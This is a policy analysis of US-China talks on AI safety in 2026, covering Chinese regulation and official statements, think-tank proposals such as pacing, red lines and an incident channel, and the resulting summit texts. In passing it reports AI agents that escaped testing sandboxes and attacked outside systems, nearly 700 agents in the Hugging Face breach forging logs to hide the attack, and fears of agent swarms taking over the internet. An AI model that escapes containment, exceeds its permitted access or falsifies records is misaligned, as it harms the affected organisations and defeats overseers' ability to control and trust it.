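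### China's safety rules and its plans for global governance

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, but they do little about the dangers that brought the two governments together. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover an agent that a laboratory is still testing internally, although an agent can escape at that stage too. The security tests that companies must pass focus on the text a model produces, including politically forbidden content.

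Voluntary guidance goes further. In 2025 a government standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an appendix lists loss of control first among its principles and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to shut a system down at once.

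The committee released version 3.0 at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which ran from 14 September to 20 September, the day of the New York talks. Xinhua's *守护智能时代网络家园安全* (2026) reports that the new version updates the classification of risks and adjusts the recommended countermeasures. China therefore had a current official document on AI risk when its negotiators met Bessent, but the document does not bind Chinese companies.

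Xi had also begun to sound more worried. In a speech to Chinese scientists on 8 July, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to warning that it already was.

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He also said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). That memo comes from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. MIRI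 chose statements that support its case, but Xi did make them, and the two governments later discussed something close to an early warning system.

Xi's Shanghai speech was mainly about global AI governance, not relations with Washington. Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at the foreign ministry, summarised it in late August at a United Nations event in Xi'an (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). He said Xi wanted open-source development, a global framework that gives developing countries a real say, and AI that remains "under human control at all times". Sun added that a few countries and companies must not monopolise AI resources. He described the UN as the main channel for governing AI and listed the new World AI Cooperation Organization among China's contributions.

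That position made bilateral talks slightly awkward for Beijing. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Other countries might reasonably ask why China was now negotiating about AI with the United States alone.

### The public line from July to September

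#### Silence about the talks

Beijing made no public comment when Reuters reported the planned talks on 21 July. It had not yet chosen its delegation, so it may have had nothing to announce.

Chinese officials were much quicker to answer accusations. After the White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling an American model, China's Ministry of Commerce denied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that Chinese companies had done this, and called distillation a common practice in both countries.

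#### The claim that Washington was afraid

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference. Chinese officials did not give this explanation. The Global Times, published under the Communist Party's People's Daily, wrote on 26 July that Chinese open-source models had become good enough to alarm American laboratories and that "the United States' panic makes sense".

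The timing undermines part of this explanation. The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks, two months before the Shanghai partnerships, so the partnerships cannot have been the reason. Reports that Chinese officials kept stressing how much the talks mattered also make it hard to believe that only Washington was eager. In May, Bessent had made the opposite claim, that the talks were possible because America was ahead. Each account let its audience believe that the other country had come to the talks in a weaker position.

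Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, was more pessimistic. He expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology or export controls, according to Asia Times. He thought Trump wanted an easy political success before the November midterm elections, and that Washington was using the talks to promote global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. He wrote that China only wanted a fairer voice in setting those rules.

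#### The regulator's warning on 1 September

The most specific official statement came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, three weeks before the New York meeting. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the regulator's cybersecurity bureau, described five kinds of AI risk. Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives her remarks in full.

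Her second point was the warning about "extreme AI loss of control risks", as Reuters translated it. Wang said several technology giants had recently disclosed models getting out of control. She said agents in safety tests had escaped the sandboxes meant to contain them and attacked real systems belonging to others. She did not name the companies, but the description fits the breach of Hugging Face. Days earlier, OpenAI and outside researchers had said that nearly 700 agents took part in that attack and tried to hide it by forging logs.

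Wang also said that frontier models had become so good at finding software flaws that defenders could no longer rely mainly on fixing them. She warned about agents with full control of a user's computer, such as the popular program OpenClaw, which an attacker could use to spy or to get into a company's network. An American official could have listed much the same practical worries.

The fifth risk was "technological hegemony", which Wang accused unnamed countries of pursuing. In her account, this includes using export controls to block supply chains and producing false test reports to smear other countries' models. She may have had the American government's evaluations of DeepSeek in mind. If so, technical talks would be harder than they sound, because two governments need to trust each other's tests to agree on when a model is dangerous. The regulator whose experts would probably be involved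 had just suggested that some foreign tests were propaganda.

#### The demand for equal limits

Chen reported that in the same week, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media criticised Anthropic and argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. The blog's argument is commentary, but it matches the official complaint about double standards.

Equal limits are hard to design because a rule that applies identically to both countries can still favor one of them. If both governments barred companies from training any model more capable than the best existing one, American laboratories would keep whatever lead they had on the day the rule took effect. Compulsory tests before open release would also apply to everyone, but would mostly burden Chinese companies. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to examine who a rule affects in practice as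 well as whether its wording is neutral.

#### The foreign ministry's answer on 14 September

On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. Trump played the idea down that Sunday, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

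At the foreign ministry's briefing on Monday, a Reuters reporter asked about both the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warning about China. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records his full answer, which is three sentences long. Guo said that AI was important to the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance and serve no one's interest.

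Journalists disagreed about what Guo was rejecting. Curi and Caputo described his answer as pushback against American companies' calls to slow down, Castillo and Chan as a reply to the call to hold China back. The second interpretation fits his words better, because he never mentioned a slowdown. In the Chinese version, which Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) took from state television, the question is about American companies calling China's AI a threat, and Guo criticises the spreading of "threat narratives". The English "fear-mongering" makes it sound as if he was dismissing the dangers of AI, which would have contradicted the internet regulator's warning two weeks earlier.

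Guo did not endorse a slowdown either, and the phrase "open and inclusive development" suggests the opposite goal. Earlier in the briefing, he had described proposals Xi made at a weekend summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that China will chair in 2027. They included an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" and a BRICS community for open-source AI. China was offering its models to developing countries that same week, so it had little reason to support a pause designed by its American competitors.

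Around the same time, the minister of state security published his article naming Mythos as a threat. The article also called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", Castillo and Chan reported. Beijing's public position just before the talks was therefore that AI's dangers needed managing but did not justify holding China back.

#### The description of the dialogue on 28 September

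After the Washington summit announced a standing dialogue, a correspondent for Turkey's Anadolu Agency raised the issue of the United Nations. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), the correspondent asked whether a channel between two countries was closer to the American model and marked a shift in China's position, and whether it could be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide.

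Guo did not directly answer either part. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel, then said that China was willing to keep in contact with the United States "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called this an important route to AI that benefits everyone and integral to a relationship of strategic stability based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

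A week earlier, Guo had used the same phrase about strategic stability to describe the aims of Xi's whole visit, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). The ministry was treating the AI dialogue as part of the general relationship. Xinhua uses "reciprocity" to translate *duideng*, which can also mean "on an equal footing". National Business Daily's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026) gives the Chinese text. Guo did not mention runaway agents or cyberattacks, although, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent had said that the dialogue could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

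### Three explanations of Beijing's aims

Beijing may have wanted the talks because it feared losing control of AI, wanted to be treated as America's equal, or hoped the US would ease its restrictions. These motives can coexist, and different parts of the government may weigh them differently. For example, an internet regulator thinks about AI agents breaking into networks, while a trade negotiator thinks about chip restrictions.

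The best evidence that Beijing's concern was real comes from statements made to Chinese audiences. The standards committee put loss of control into its framework in 2025, before anyone had planned these talks, and Xi gave his July warning to Chinese scientists. Neither was an obvious way to influence Washington. But guidance and speeches take little effort, and Chinese laboratories continued to publish powerful models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

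A wish for equal standing explains why Chinese officials treated the talks as a summit achievement, and why official statements and commentary mention equality and fairness so often. It does not explain why the regulator went into such detail about sandboxes and agents.

The evidence for the third motive is Wang's complaint about export controls, the analysts' view that Beijing cared about limits on open-weight models, and what happened in Geneva. The evidence against it is that the Chinese came to New York even though, by Greer's account, the talks excluded chip controls. But Greer said this afterwards, and Beijing may have hoped to raise the subject.

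Beijing's future behaviour would be better evidence than its statements:

| Main motive | What Beijing would probably do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | Send specialists who test models, report accidents at Chinese laboratories, and require tests before a developer publishes weights | Sharing only what is already public, and leaving its own developers free to publish untested models |
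| Equal standing | Insist on matching ranks, duties and announcements, and show less interest in technical work once the dialogue exists | Accepting useful measures that place a heavier burden on China |
| Easier access to American technology and markets | Offer safety measures in return for chips or for lighter limits on Chinese models, and suspend the talks when Washington adds restrictions | Continuing to cooperate after new restrictions, without asking for anything in return |

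By this standard, equal standing and real concern look like stronger reasons for attending than the wish to ease restrictions. Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen in November, two months after the Washington summit, despite the new American rule on remote access to chips. A government interested only in concessions might have refused. The other two motives are harder to tell apart, because a government that wants to look responsible would make many of the same speeches as one that is afraid. Beijing's response to a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would distinguish them. The best-known runaway agents of 2026 were American, so Beijing has not yet had to choose in public between reporting an embarrassing accident and hiding it.

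## What researchers and policy groups proposed

Researchers in both countries began publishing advice on the AI talks before the May summit. Some advised the governments on whom to send and how to handle a crisis. Others wanted common definitions, shared tests, red lines or limits on the speed of AI development. Sceptics in Washington doubted that China would keep any promise.

### Who should negotiate

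The Asia Society gave the most detailed advice on the negotiating teams. Its analysts accept that distrust and rivalry are fundamental problems, but think disorganised bureaucracies may be the more immediate obstacle. They describe an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with power. As a result, the two presidents can endorse a dialogue that their officials are not equipped to continue.

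The analysts divide the necessary work into five parts: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting political approval. No American agency does all five. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories, but it cannot stop a release, and its political position is weak. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing evaluations, although it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 the next month.

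The roadmap does not rank the agencies, but its reasoning implies an order in which they would join the talks:

1. The Treasury, under Bessent, manages the diplomacy and coordinates the others.
2. CAISI takes part from the start in any serious discussion of frontier models.
3. The NSA joins once the scope of the talks is clearer. It knows a great deal about AI, but an intelligence agency is an awkward guest at a first meeting.
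4. The Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration join when the agenda reaches nuclear and biological weapons. They have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

The State Department's arms-control bureau would be the natural choice for questions of deterrence and escalation, but the analysts doubt that arms-control methods suit products that private companies build and sell.

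The analysts find similar confusion in Beijing. The internet regulator approves AI services for public use, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the security ministries deal with espionage and cybercrime, but no Chinese body specialises in the risks of frontier models. CAISI's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although some of its members do. The analysts hope the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of those members and give them real authority. They also suggest watching whether China's team includes Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

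The analysts expect one or two years of work to produce a loose set of arrangements rather than a treaty. Testing bodies would exchange technical findings, senior officials would supervise them, and the two governments would try small confidence-building measures on risks they both recognise. The roadmap is inconsistent about where to begin. In the summary, the analysts put cybersecurity and biological misuse first, but in the main text they warn that Chinese hacking makes cyber operations particularly sensitive. They write that nuclear and biological risks may be easier because neither government wants that knowledge to reach third parties.

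The roadmap's explanation of the failure in Geneva is less well supported than its account of the agencies, since Carnegie's account of that meeting points to clashing aims. Better-organised agencies cannot make a government willing to share information. The roadmap is more convincing about what happens once leaders agree, because officials cannot warn another country about a dangerous capability they cannot measure.

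### Preventing accidents from becoming conflicts

In a paper dated 17 May, Yao Xu and three colleagues at Fudan University proposed that the bilateral channel focus on crisis communication, miscalculation, military AI, the misuse of models and emergency response. They would leave the wider task of making AI benefit everyone to multilateral bodies, which fits Beijing's view that the UN should be the main forum.

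Their main reason is that AI makes it harder for a government to distinguish a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack, because a system may act on its own and outsiders may be unable to trace why. For example, if an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese port's computers, officials in Beijing might assume that the Pentagon had sent it. A quick, believable explanation would be useful even between governments that distrust each other.

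The Fudan scholars are less even-handed about the obstacles. They list divided American politics, hostility to China in Washington and disagreements between US agencies, but no Chinese equivalents. They also expected the dialogue, with trade teams in charge, to lean towards trade issues and take up export controls, which by Greer's account it did not.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy is the Chinese partner in the unofficial dialogue with Brookings. That dialogue began in 2019 and has also worked on the danger from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press. The centre's report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, starts from the presidents' agreement in May to launch government talks. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the centre, has proposed red lines on AI in nuclear command instead of a total ban.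 Neither military is likely to let the other inspect its command systems, so each side would have to trust the other to comply.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, recommended official talks on military uses of AI, a leaders' summit that included AI, and a role for technical experts in unofficial dialogues. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met, but the Treasury Department led the American side of the government talks, which made detailed work on military systems less likely.

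The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, followed both summits closely and collected its experts' work in *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). In May, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi wrote that the Beijing summit showed how little progress the two countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls. By 14 September, two of their colleagues were discussing why AI safeguards might be the main focus of the next summit. CSIS's main paper on the subject, *The State of AI Global Governance*, by Christopher Collins and Aalok Mehta, came out on 21 September, a day too late for the New York negotiators but three days before the presidents met.

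### Agreed definitions

The most modest proposal came from Paul Triolo, who suggested in July that negotiators start by agreeing on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Later promises would depend on those terms. If the governments promised to warn each other about dangerous frontier models, for example, both would need to know which models the promise covered.

The obvious definitions all have problems. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to state but could miss a smaller model that learned its skills by distillation. A threshold based on what a model can do is more relevant, but the American one, set under Trump's June order, is classified. Publishing it could reveal how American agencies attack and defend networks, so Bessent's negotiators could hardly offer it to Beijing.

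In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz wanted the two sides to define a broader term, a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published the paper ten days before the New York meeting. The phrase came from a commentary by China's state broadcaster, which had asked Washington to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. Conner and his colleagues saw the request as a possible opening.

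But a model like Mythos is both a security threat and a commercial product. The authors concede that either side could always find a way to reject a definition, and they cite Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses. They suggest that the two governments start with a narrow definition, for instance one limited to agents that break into outside computers without being told to. That would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring either country to call the other's products dangerous.

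### Shared methods for testing models

Before the Geneva talks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argued that exchanging standards and procedures for testing AI would improve safety, build trust and be politically achievable. It reasoned that the subject was mostly civilian, so the two sides could leave military secrets aside.

That reasoning was weaker by 2026, when the most important tests measured how well a model could hack and intelligence agencies were helping to design them. A rival could also learn from a detailed test which abilities its designers feared. China's internet regulator had already complained about false foreign test reports.

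According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Because GLM-5.2 was openly released, CAISI could download and test it without asking anyone, while Chinese testers had no way to examine Mythos.

The two countries could avoid some of these difficulties by exchanging methods and having each government test its own models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommended a similar approach. It proposed that the bilateral dialogue write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the technical details. Verification would be the hard part, because the results would be only as reliable as the government reporting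 them.

### Common red lines

A red line is something that no AI system should do, or that no developer should let it do. Prominent scientists from both countries have already signed lists of red lines through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The list agreed in Beijing in 2024 rules out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own.

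Shortly before the May summit, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) urged the two countries to work together on the risk of losing control of AI. The three American researchers had just returned from China, where they had made the same case. In July, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), observed that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, even as they split into rival technological blocs.

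Agreeing that an outcome would be terrible is easier than defining when a laboratory has come too close to it. The rule on self-improvement is an example. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People at Anthropic had approved that use, so a red line that depends on human approval would also have to specify how much of the work those people must understand.

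### "Pacing the frontier"

The most ambitious proposal came from employees of leading AI companies, more than 1,200 of whom signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter.

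The signatories argued that AI might soon do most AI research. Each generation of models could then speed up work on the next, until capabilities grew faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They thought society might need more time, but that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. They therefore wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down together, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

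Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The letter does not specify a mechanism. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favoured a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with limits on both sides and checks on compliance. Compliance would be harder to check for AI, because a satellite can spot a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

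Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, other critics suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, accepts that the evidence points to rapid progress towards automated research, but says it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI or how dangerous the result will be. It still favours some preparation.

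#### Why the administration refused

Sam Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. There was no public sign in September that he had persuaded any of them. On September 8, Bessent said publicly, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In June, Bessent had called China overtaking the United States the "biggest risk" of AI, according to an article on Senator Banks's website (2026).

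Most of the administration's objections came after 12 September, when Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) collects the replies. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears "a hoax" and questioned why any industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies, and said that laboratories worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

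Sacks was partly right, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training for a time after their models hacked outside companies in July. But the letter was about longer pauses, and holding back for a year while competitors continue hurts a company much more than a short pause to repair safeguards. The suspicion about motives may also be fair, but the danger could still be real.

Bessent's objection is the most serious one, because a slowdown that China ignored could cost the United States its lead. It was also a prediction that he could have tested by asking. The Center for American Progress recommended doing exactly that. Its authors wanted the Americans to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach, take questions from the Chinese, and then ask outright whether China would consider ways of pacing development. Besides a definition of security threats, they proposed four results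 for the September meetings:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on controlling models
- a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control of AI

Companies have a commercial reason to keep some alignment methods secret, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. This weakens the paper's case for publishing research, which relies on the claim that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage.

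There was little sign that Beijing would have agreed to pacing. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the call to slow down and Washington's refusal as ways of containing China. Amodei had made that interpretation easy by asking for continued chip controls in the same essay. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are also generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. A limit that froze the two countries in their current positions would confirm their fears by keeping China behind.

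### Whether to talk at all

Sceptics argue that Beijing can benefit from talks without keeping any promises. In their view, Chinese officials can learn what worries the Americans and how they test for it, use a friendly atmosphere to delay new restrictions while Chinese laboratories catch up, and demand concessions for each further meeting. The Fudan scholars, who disagree with this view, attribute a version of it to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They also cite the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research group, which considers past technology dialogues with China to have involved much process but little substance.

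China's record gives the sceptics some support. It ended climate talks with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Harding (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Xi Comes to Washington*, points to the promises Beijing made in May. By early September, Chinese purchases of American soybeans had only recently picked up, and the Boeing order was reportedly "falling apart". If China is slow to keep trade promises, which are easy to check, there is less reason to expect it to keep promises about what happens inside its laboratories.

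Harding does not oppose discussing AI, but he wants American officials to remain sceptical of guardrails they cannot enforce or verify, refuse any deal that weakens chip controls, and judge the summit by what China does afterwards. He cites an estimate that Chinese AI companies could overcome their shortage of computing power in two to three years, so selling them chips now would give up an advantage while it still matters.

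Anthropic supported talks while taking a hard line on technology. In May it argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling and distillation, and that this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The lead could also hinder those efforts, because a country that is well behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts any limits.

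Advocates of talks mostly accept that Beijing is unreliable but argue that the danger exists anyway. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that Chinese models would soon match Mythos, and that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Carnegie's Scott Singer wrote that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy but that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024". Mark MacCarthy argued in Tech Policy Press in July that both sides should welcome the dialogue as a way out of an escalating contest.

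Conner and his colleagues add that talks require self-interest rather than trust. They argue that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that an uncontrolled American model that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. This would give Beijing a reason to take warnings seriously whatever it thinks of Washington, but a weaker reason to report its own accidents.

The sceptics make a persuasive case against giving China chips, access to models or details of American tests, because the United States could not take any of those back if China broke its word. Their case against an emergency line or a regular meeting is weaker. If China never used the line, Washington would have lost little, as long as it had made no concessions to get it and did not relax its own defences in expectation of a warning.

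In September the two governments took up the ideas that demanded least of them:

| Proposal | Supporters | What the governments did in September |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency channel | Center for American Progress, Fudan University, Triolo in DigiChina | The US proposed an alert system in New York, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc. The Washington summit then produced an incident channel. |
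| Regular talks | Center for American Progress | They announced a standing dialogue. |
| Technical agencies at the table | Asia Society | Trade negotiators led both delegations in New York. |
| Common definitions, tests or red lines | Triolo, CNAS, IFP, Kelly and colleagues | They announced none. |
| A way to pace AI development | Laboratory employees, Center for American Progress | Trump and Bessent rejected a slowdown. Bessent offered only to discuss "shared risks", Curi and Caputo reported. |
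| No concessions on chips | Harding, Carnegie Endowment | Greer said the New York talks excluded chip controls. |

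## What New York and the Washington summit produced

The New York talks on Sunday 20 September produced one specific idea on AI, an American proposal that the two governments tell each other about serious incidents. By the following Saturday, both had announced a version of it in writing. Their announcements on AI were only three sentences long each.

### The New York talks

Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI. Late that day, the two Americans briefed reporters in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two sides to share a view of "common goals and common threats", and argued that the world's top two AI powers should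 be more open with each other.

Bessent was asking for less than in May, when he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Under that protocol, laboratories in both countries would have had to change how they handle their models, whereas a notification mechanism requires nothing of a government until something has gone wrong. The offer was also easy for Beijing to consider, because the best-known runaway agents of 2026 were American and Washington would have had to report most of the embarrassing incidents.

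The trade half of the meeting got further. Bessent and Greer said the two sides had agreed to start running the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had discussed in Beijing in May. *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) describes it as a process for each side to identify possible tariff cuts on non-strategic goods. Greer said the negotiators were still discussing which goods would qualify, and mentioned consumer and farm products, energy and medical devices. Rare earths were also expected to be on the agenda, and at the end of the week the two countries were still working on American complaints about shortages.

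China's public account was much vaguer about AI. According to Sedensky, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Bessent and He had talked about issues "relating to AI", without specifics, and had held "candid, in-depth and constructive" discussions on trade. It did not mention the American proposal or He's answer. One possible reason is that a vice premier could not accept such an offer without Xi's approval. Beijing may also have wanted to save the news for the presidents, since its officials had described the AI talks as a major result for the summit.

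Some early coverage overstated what the two countries had agreed. The headline on Sedensky's article credited both with the proposal, although the article attributes it only to the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism was an "initial outcome" and a precedent that other countries might follow, but on 21 September it was still only a US offer. Chen also called it significant that both sides had agreed to keep talking, a claim that was better supported.

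The presidents were due to meet on Thursday 24 September, so officials had three days to turn the offer into something both could announce. Axios' sources had thought lower-ranking officials might continue the talks on Monday.

### What the presidents said about AI

Xi was in the United States from Wednesday to Friday, on his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. He and Trump held their main talks at the White House on Thursday morning. The fullest account of Xi's remarks on AI is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

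Xi told Trump that both countries were strong in AI and that they might compete but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". An American official would probably have heard that as a complaint about export controls, which the New York talks had excluded. Xi then suggested that they continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He added that people must keep AI under their control.

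Of Xi's suggestions, joint work against misuse was the most practical and the closest to what Bessent had wanted in May. The sentences on AI that the two governments published afterwards mention neither that suggestion nor the principle of human control. Xi and Biden had affirmed human control in Lima in 2024, but only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's recorded comments were mostly about the visit as a whole. He called the meeting "one of Friendship, Strength, and Success" and told reporters on Friday that the two sides had made great strides, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The article contrasts his repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's more cautious tone. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had called AI companies' fears "a hoax", but he still approved a channel solely for AI incidents serious enough to tell a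 rival about. A president can think talk of human extinction is overblown and still want to hear about a break-in at a bank.

### The two official texts

Trump and Xi did not issue a joint statement. Each government published its own list of results, as both had done after the Lima meeting in 2024. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came out at about 11.30 p.m. in Washington on Friday, 25 September. About six hours later, on Saturday afternoon in Beijing, Xinhua confirmed the AI dialogue and the channel in a news flash. It published the full Chinese list in English that night as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

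The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences on AI. Here they are beside the Chinese ones:

| Subject | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the dialogue exists yet | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
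| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

#### A shared draft

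The wording is so similar that the two governments were probably working from an agreed draft. In the foreign ministry's account of Thursday's talks, published more than a day before the White House fact sheet, Xi proposed exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits". Officials had probably settled that phrase before the presidents met. China's full list appeared about ten hours after the fact sheet, so Chinese translators could have copied some of the wording from the English.

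If so, the governments either chose the remaining differences in wording or did not edit them out. The difference in tense looks minor. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to set it up. In both versions, the incident channel has yet to be built.

#### "By November" and "in November"

The American text sets a deadline of "by November", while the Chinese text gives November as the month of the meeting. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. A mid-November meeting would fit the Chinese text but would be late on a strict reading of "by November".

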